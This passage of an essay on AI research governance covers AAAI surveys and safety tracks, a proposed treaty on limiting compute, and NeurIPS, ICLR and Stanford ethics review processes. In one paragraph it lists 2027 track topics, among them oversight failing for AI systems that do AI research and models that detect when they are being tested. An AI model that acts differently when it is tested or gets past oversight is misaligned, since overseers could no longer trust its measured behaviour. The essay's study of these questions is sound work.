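| The public should control AGI that private companies develop | 82% | unknown |
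| Scaling up current AI is unlikely to produce AGI | 76% | unknown |
| Research should not halt until safety mechanisms exist | 70% | unknown |

Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Conitzer and Russell do not state how many chose ethics and safety, but nearly all their percentages match whole numbers of people out of 160 (71.88 percent, for example, is 115 people). About a third of the 475 respondents therefore seem to have answered, and people who care about safety were probably more likely to do so. If 115 people favoured technical research, the share among all respondents could be between 24 and 91 percent, depending on the views of those who did not answer.

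The sample also differs from the people who now submit papers to the AAAI. More than half of the respondents were in North America and 20 percent were in Asia. The AAAI (2026) received nearly 29,000 papers from over 75,000 authors for the main track of its 2026 conference, and about 20,000 of the papers came from China. Researchers in China may well have different views on regulation or public control, and the survey reached few of them.

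The safety figures still suggest that interested researchers want more research and education, with a smaller majority favouring regulation. In the report's chapter on evaluation, 75 percent also agreed that a lack of rigour in testing AI systems is holding back AI research, so better tests would have support from people whose main interest is capability.

Teaching safety does not ensure that graduates will work on it. One respondent wrote, "My students graduate and do exactly the opposite of what the world needs". Universities can teach students to find dangerous behaviour in models, but a frontier company may then offer them far more money to make models more capable.

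### Why so many opposed a halt

The 70 percent who opposed a halt may still have been concerned about safety. The proposal was to stop until safety mechanisms existed, which could take decades, whereas the 2023 letter called for a six-month pause. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the majority as people who either did not support a halt or thought nobody could enforce one. Some of them might therefore accept a halt that bound every developer.

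Someone can also oppose a halt and have priorities other than AGI. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* reports that 77 percent prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites a late 2022 survey of 327 people from the Association for Computational Linguistics, another professional society, in which 36 percent thought that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the level of nuclear war. In a separate survey of 2,407 paid online respondents in the United States, 59 percent supported the calls for a pause. The surveys of the public and of AI researchers asked about pauses of very different lengths, so they do not establish that the public is more cautious.

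The answer on public control is harder to interpret. TechSpot describes the 82 percent as wanting public ownership of AGI, which goes further than control. A government controls a private nuclear power station, for example, through licences and inspections without owning it. Respondents who wanted strict licensing and respondents who wanted to nationalise AI companies could have given the same answer. Either policy would go much further than the White House Accord of 2026.

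All these answers predate the advances of 2026. Someone who doubted in early 2025 that current methods could lead to AGI had little reason to want a halt, since dangerous systems seemed far away. They seem closer now that Claude leads some of Anthropic's research. The shift Selman described after 2009 took only five years, and researchers have had more to react to since the 2025 survey.

### Conference tracks on safety

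The most specific request in the presidents' 2023 letter was for conference tracks. The AAAI's main conference has had a track on safety or alignment every year since then, but the first one was not a response to the letter. The AAAI introduced a safety track for its 2023 conference and circulated the *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* in July 2022, before ChatGPT existed (AAAI, 2022).

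| Conference | Safety track | Details |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI-23 | Safe and Robust AI | New that year, with an emphasis on verification, uncertainty and safe control |
| AAAI-24 | Safe, Robust and Responsible AI | First call for papers after the presidents' letter |
| AAAI-25 | AI Alignment | 586 pages of proceedings |
| AAAI-26 | AI Alignment | No separate submission count in the proceedings |
| AAAI-27 | AI Alignment | Topics include AI systems that do AI research |

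The letter may have had a small effect on the name. The AAAI added the word "Responsible" for the 2024 conference, which matches what the presidents had asked for, though the organisers might have done this anyway.

The change in subject matter is more important. Much of the 2023 call covered topics suited to engineers working on robots or self-driving cars, such as detecting anomalies and making decisions with limited information. In its call for the 2027 track, the AAAI (2026) asks how people can oversee AI systems that do AI research, including safety research, and how they would recognise when that oversight was failing. It also asks what outsiders should be able to see of models that companies use only internally, and how measurements are affected when a model can detect that it is being tested. These were pressing problems at frontier companies in 2026. The AAAI's panel thought an intelligence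 explosion unlikely in 2009, but recursive self-improvement is now a keyword that authors can choose for their papers.

The organisers want researchers to treat alignment problems "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research", and several rules support this aim. Reviewers judge a paper partly on its relevance to alignment and can give credit for a dataset, a measurement or a tool, so a good safety test does not have to compete directly with a method that improves performance. The AAAI also limits each author to ten submissions to the technical track but does not count papers on alignment or social impact, so a productive author can add an alignment paper without giving up another submission. Because this exemption may also tempt authors who have reached the limit to relabel other work as alignment, the reviewers' test of relevance is important.

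The alignment track is small. The AAAI (2025) published the 2025 track's papers as one of the 28 issues of the conference proceedings. The issue has 586 pages, enough for about 70 papers of eight or nine pages each. The next conference reviewed about 23,000 papers in its main track, nearly twice as many as the year before. Alignment submissions would also have to nearly double to keep the same share of the total. Without counts for the alignment track, outsiders cannot tell whether alignment is catching up or falling behind at the AAAI.

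Rossi wrote in the 2025 report that ethics, safety and related subjects had become central themes at all major AI conferences. But safety in the narrower sense was still the subject of only a small share of the papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS that year.

Those three conferences also offer a rough comparison for judging the presidents' letter. The AAAI does not run them, yet the number of safety papers they accepted rose about sevenfold between 2023 and 2025. The AAAI's decisions therefore cannot explain such widespread growth. A more likely cause is that models became more capable, which gave researchers new faults to study.

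A track is also slow to increase the amount of safety work. A student who chooses alignment because of the 2027 conference might take five years to finish a doctorate. If a dangerous capability is two years away, most of that student's research will come too late. Established researchers who switch subjects can contribute sooner, and a track makes switching less risky because they know where they can publish.

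### A new association for safe AI

Some researchers have also founded the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), whose stated mission is to ensure that AI systems "are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". Its first conference, in February 2025, drew 700 people in person and many more online. Conitzer and Russell welcomed the association as a place where researchers who study present harms, such as discrimination, can meet those who study loss of control. The two groups have often competed for attention. In the AAAI survey, 55.63 percent of those who answered the ethics and safety questions wanted the groups to coordinate better, and 76.25 percent thought joint conferences would be effective.

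The new association's conference has included far stronger proposals than those of the AAAI's presidents. At the second conference, in 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks until developers can build it safely, which could take decades.

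The coalition would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Inspectors would monitor large groups of AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) outside a monitored site.

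Because better algorithms would undermine limits on chips, Scher and colleagues also want governments to draw on their experience with nuclear and chemical weapons to prohibit some research on algorithms. This would be much more restrictive than the recombinant DNA moratorium, which postponed certain experiments for about seven months, and would need enforcement far beyond one funder's grants. A student could break the law by publishing an efficient training method, even if the method had harmless uses. Scher and colleagues want to keep the prohibited area as narrow as possible, and acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

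The AAAI publishes the proceedings in which this paper appears, but publication does not imply endorsement. It does let other researchers examine and cite the proposal like any other work. Proposals to restrict research used to come mainly from outside the field, and they are likely to improve if specialists in algorithms and chips criticise them in detail.

Like the AAAI, IASEAI can bring people together and publish their work, but it cannot require a frontier company to follow its advice. A society devoted to safety can probably agree on firmer positions than one with members from every part of AI, but it may have less influence on researchers who do not already care about safety.

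### Did the statements change behaviour?

The AAAI's statements mostly recorded what its leading members already thought. The 2009 panel and the 2023 letter required nothing of any company, and the safety track predated the letter's call for more tracks. The statements' tone followed what AI could do at the time. The panel saw little urgency when progress was slow, and the 2025 report described urgent risks once capable models were in wide use. A body that waits for visible capabilities before warning of risks will tend to leave safety researchers too little time.

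A statement can affect what people consider respectable even if it changes nothing directly. In 2009 the AAAI's panel described concern about loss of control as a preoccupation of the general public, futurists and science fiction writers. Young researchers could reasonably have concluded that studying loss of control would harm their academic careers. If any did, the panel may have delayed some safety work, though nobody can measure how much. The 2025 report and the alignment tracks should have the opposite effect, since students can now cite both to a supervisor who doubts that alignment is a proper subject.

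The AAAI could easily make its findings more useful. It has contact details for tens of thousands of authors, so it could put the same questions to a random sample every year. A thousand answers would give a margin of error of about three percentage points, if the people who replied resembled those who did not. It could also ask whether researchers would support a slowdown that bound every company, to distinguish those who oppose slowing down from those who only think a slowdown could not be enforced. If it published the number of submissions to the alignment track, anyone could follow the track's share of all submissions.

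Changing what researchers do would take a more specific request. Berg's group named the experiments it wanted colleagues to postpone, so every laboratory knew whether it was complying. The AAAI's members could likewise agree not to do a particular kind of work, such as letting an AI system design and train its successor without human supervision. A company could replace a few people who refused, but it would have more trouble if refusal were common among the few who know how to run its largest training projects. Many of those people have already said publicly that they want the means to slow down.

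## Impact statements and ethics review at NeurIPS

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS can enforce its norms by rejecting papers, a penalty that the AAAI's public statements lacked. Since 2020 it has used this power to make authors consider what harm their work might do. Its rules also cover many subjects outside AI safety, such as privacy and research participants' pay.

### The statements of 2020

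In early 2020, NeurIPS announced that every paper submitted that year had to include a section on its broader impact, covering its ethical aspects and its possible good and bad consequences for society. Researchers submitting very theoretical work could write that this did not apply to them. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst et al., 2021) explains that reviewers checked whether the section was adequate, but that NeurIPS would not reject a paper for a poor section alone.

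*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 90 percent of the papers made a real attempt at a statement, and 185 opted out. Three-quarters of theory papers included one, even though their authors were allowed to opt out. The median statement was 138 words long.

In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, just under half of authors had spent less than an hour on their impact statement, and the vast majority had spent less than two hours. Authors also wrote more about benefits than harms. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 synonyms of "negative", though this is a crude measure because an author can describe a benefit without calling it positive.

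Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read a sample of 300 statements more closely and, according to Ashurst and colleagues, found that 24 percent discussed bias, 21 percent robustness and reliability, 19 percent privacy, 10 percent the environment, 10 percent interpretability and 6 percent effects on labour. Neither loss of control over AI nor help with making weapons is among these common themes. Authors mostly named harms that their field was already discussing, so the statements were of limited use as an early warning.

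The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards, and its authors included Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Ilya Sutskever, who in 2026 all supported work on ways to slow AI development. OpenAI had started giving outside developers access to the model in June 2020, six months before the conference, so the statement could inform readers about the risks but came too late to affect whether OpenAI built or released the model.

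### From statement to checklist

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. Authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility, so the organisers introduced a checklist of good research practice, which NeurIPS (2021) based partly on guidance from other computer science bodies. Authors now had to state whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society, but could answer no.

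Only 32.9 percent of the papers accepted in 2021 discussed societal impact, according to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022). The researchers searched for phrases such as "societal impact", which could have missed some discussions, but they found none in a dozen of the papers that the search had excluded. The large drop from 2020 suggests that many authors had written a statement that year only because they had to.

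Liu and colleagues also read 231 of the 2021 statements. Only 11 percent proposed a way to reduce the harm they described, and in five statements (2 percent) the authors said they had already put one into practice. Other authors left the problem to the people who would use the method, to later research or to the whole subfield.

In April 2023 NeurIPS adopted a code of ethics. In *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, Samy Bengio, Luccioni and Raji (2023) argued that researchers can often reduce harm through practical steps such as better documentation and more careful release of models. Under the code, authors should consider any foreseeable way their technology could injure or kill people, through direct use, side effects or misuse. They should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. The conference does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons systems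 more lethal.

### The rules in 2026

The checklist is still compulsory, and NeurIPS rejects papers that lack it without reviewing them. In its handbook for 2026, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to consider negative impacts but does not require a separate section on them. A paper that raises ethical concerns goes through these steps:

1. A reviewer or an area chair (a senior researcher who oversees the reviewing of a group of papers) flags it.
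2. Ethics reviewers assess the concern and suggest ways to reduce the harm.
3. The authors read these comments and can reply.
4. The ordinary reviewers and the area chair take the comments into account when they decide on the paper.

In extreme cases, the program chairs, who run the selection process, can reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, but ethics reviewers cannot reject papers. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) described the review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process" and asked each volunteer to review up to five papers, mostly within two weeks in July.

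Ethical concerns can also lower a paper's ordinary score. Reviewers may give the two highest scores only to papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations. But answering no on the checklist usually doesn't get a paper rejected, and NeurIPS asks reviewers to reward authors who are open about possible harm. This encourages honesty, but it also lets authors admit a problem without solving it.

Some security conferences require more than NeurIPS does. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) compared the 2026 rules of six such conferences and found that all six can reject a paper for not complying. USENIX Security, for example, requires a titled ethics section that covers the people affected, the benefits and harms, and the steps taken to reduce the harms.

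### How often NeurIPS refuses a paper

Ethical rejections are rare. The table covers the first four years of the process.

| Year | Papers flagged | Outcome on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 sent to ethics reviewers, all with strong technical reviews | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 (main track) | 265 of 9,122 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 474 or 500 of 10,858 (the chairs' reports differ) | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditions for 4 dataset papers |
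| 2023 | 502 of 13,321 | None given in the chairs' report |

In 2021, a NeurIPS submission had roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of being rejected on ethical grounds and about a 3 in 4 chance of not being accepted for some other reason. It therefore made sense for authors to spend the last week before the deadline on experiments.

The flags were also inconsistent. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (2021), by chairs Bengio, Raji and colleagues, describes an experiment in which two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 papers and reviewers on the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the flags were not purely random. Still, a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13 percent chance of being flagged by the other.

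Among flagged papers examined by two ethics reviewers, both reviewers saw an ethical issue in about 39 percent, neither did in about 35 percent, and they disagreed on the rest. Some reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them. Others had missed papers that used datasets withdrawn for ethical reasons, and the chairs later found these papers through a keyword search.

Part of the problem was the design of the review form. In 2022, reviewers flagged more than 112 papers without giving a reason, according to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022). The next year, NeurIPS required reviewers to name at least one area of concern. Clearer forms help, but researchers choosing a project still cannot predict which ones reviewers will flag.

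### What authors change after a flag

The best recent evidence comes from a sister conference, ICLR, which publishes every submission and review. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) identified 2,498 ICLR submissions with an ethics flag, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers found later versions of 446 of those and compared each with its ICLR submission.

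| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Measures taken in the 76 papers included removing information that identified people, adding safety tests and restricting access to data. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions from the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, and the reviewers at the next conference would not know about it.

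Some of the 83 percent who changed nothing or only the wording were not at fault, because some flags are mistaken. If ICLR's flags were as unreliable as those at NeurIPS in 2021, about 35 percent of the flagged papers needed no change, and the 76 that changed their methods would be around 26 percent of the rest. The study also leaves out anybody who gave up a project because of a flag, but some of the 76 may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. Even so, most authors with a valid flag probably left their research as it was.

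Nishi and colleagues suggest that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper. This would take little effort, and it would stop authors from escaping a concern by moving to another conference. NeurIPS could also accept more papers conditionally. All eight papers it accepted on ethical conditions in 2021 made it into the conference. The sample is small, and the authors had a strong reason to cooperate, but the result suggests that people will change their work when acceptance depends on it and somebody checks.

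### Reviewing research before it starts

Conferences review research after it is finished, when any harm may already have been done. In 2015 the networking conference SIGCOMM accepted a study of internet censorship for which researchers had tested access to websites through the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without asking them. Rejecting the paper would not have helped those people. According to Prunkl and colleagues, the committee published it with a statement of its ethical concerns at the top.

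Stanford University reviews AI projects before funding them. Under its Ethics and Society Review, applicants to a university grant programme describe the risks their project poses to society and explain how its design will reduce them (Srikumar et al., 2022, *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*). A panel of academics from several disciplines comments and can ask for changes. The university releases the grant only after applicants complete the process.

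*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the first year of the Ethics and Society Review, which covered 41 proposals. Of the participating researchers surveyed, 58 percent felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The panel most often raised possible harm to minority groups, the need to involve the people affected, harmful uses of the research and unrepresentative data.

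The Stanford figure looks far better than 17 percent, but the two figures measure different things. Nishi and colleagues looked for changes in the papers, while the Stanford researchers reported on themselves, and applicants who hope for another grant may not want to call the review useless. The Stanford survey was also small, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 77 percent. The result is still encouraging, because changing a plan takes much less work than repeating a finished experiment.

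Asking researchers about risks early is not enough without expert help. Prunkl and colleagues describe a trial in which a British research funder asked nanoscience applicants to list the risks of their projects. Most listed minor ones such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. Several said they had felt unqualified for the task. The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other fields, and Stanford's panel provides that kind of help to everyone.

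Nishi and colleagues want conferences to review the ethics of projects early too, as a condition of submitting the full paper. This would be hard to staff. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, a year of rapid growth discussed in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Giving each submission two ethics reviews would take more than 8,600 volunteers reviewing five papers each, about 22 times the 396 volunteers that NeurIPS (2023) reported having in 2023. Funders can review projects early more easily because they handle fewer of them and already read the proposals.

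### The ACM's code of ethics

Several conferences have borrowed from the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computing. For instance, ECML PKDD's *Ethics* (2026), the code of a European machine-learning conference, states that it derives from the ACM's code through those of ICLR and the AAAI.

Under the ACM's code of ethics, members promise to avoid harm, to undo or reduce harm they cause by accident, and to report signs of danger in the systems they work on. Since 2018 the code has also called for extraordinary care in identifying and reducing the risks of machine-learning systems. The ACM investigates complaints and can expel members who break the code.

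Reading the ACM's code of ethics does not seem to change decisions on the spot. In a 2018 experiment, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about ethical choices at work. They told some participants to consider the code and found no difference between their answers and everyone else's. A code could still have slower effects that such an experiment would miss, such as giving employees something to cite when they refuse an order.

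### Paperwork or habit

Critics of the NeurIPS checklist think it has the same weakness. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025), a review of how one field uses such statements, argues that long checklists teach people to see ethics as bureaucracy. The low effort in 2020 and the drop in 2021 support this criticism. Defenders reply that habits take years to form. Prunkl and colleagues hoped that the requirement would in time produce a generation of researchers who considered the effects of their work when choosing projects. NeurIPS ended the compulsory statement before anyone could find out, and nobody has measured whether the people who wrote one later chose different projects.

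Some organisers have tried to make authors take the forms more seriously. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that EMNLP, a language-processing conference, would publish authors' answers with each accepted paper, partly to encourage authors to think harder about answers that colleagues could read.

Conferences can change authors' behaviour quickly when compliance is easy to check. For its 2027 edition, the theory conference STOC limited each author to five submissions and required a video of an author explaining each paper. Its program committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it introduced these rules because AI had made it easier to write papers without understanding them. A committee can't check whether an author has thought seriously about harm as easily as it can check whether a video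 exists.

### What the checklist does not ask

In one respect, the checklist may make it harder for safety research to keep pace with capability research, a problem it was never meant to address. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), a trial of AI help with the form, reproduces the guidance on societal impact. Authors should point out harmful applications that their work leads to directly, but NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application. A method that halves the cost of training any model doesn't lead directly to a specific harm, so its authors may have nothing to report, even though it could bring every dangerous capability closer. The guidance also lists making machine learning more efficient and accessible as a possible way to reduce harm.

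NeurIPS could ask authors who present their work as safety research whether it also makes models more capable in general. They could answer by comparing safety scores with capability scores, as Ren and colleagues did. The answer need not count against a paper, but it would give readers and funders a better idea of whether the work helps safety research keep up with capability progress.

### Companies that do not submit

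Conference rules don't apply to research that a company keeps to itself. The 2020 requirement did apply to some researchers at frontier companies, since more than 16 percent of that year's papers had an author from Alphabet, which owns Google and DeepMind. But companies choose what to submit. OpenAI presented GPT-3 at NeurIPS, then in 2023 described GPT-4 in its own report, which left out the model's size and training method. Stricter ethics rules could give companies another reason not to submit their work.

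The norm may also have spread into companies through internal reviews. Luccioni and colleagues, who chaired the 2022 ethics review, wrote that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had started major reviews of their own and had cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. The chairs had an interest in showing that their work mattered, and they did not report whether these reviews had changed or stopped any project. Internal reviews can, however, examine work that is never submitted to a conference.

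Inside a frontier company, the closest equivalent of a research grant is an allocation of compute. A company could require staff to describe the risks of a large training run and get an independent panel's agreement before they receive the compute. Amodei's proposed law would require the first step, a risk assessment. The panel would need the power to withhold compute, as Stanford can withhold a grant.
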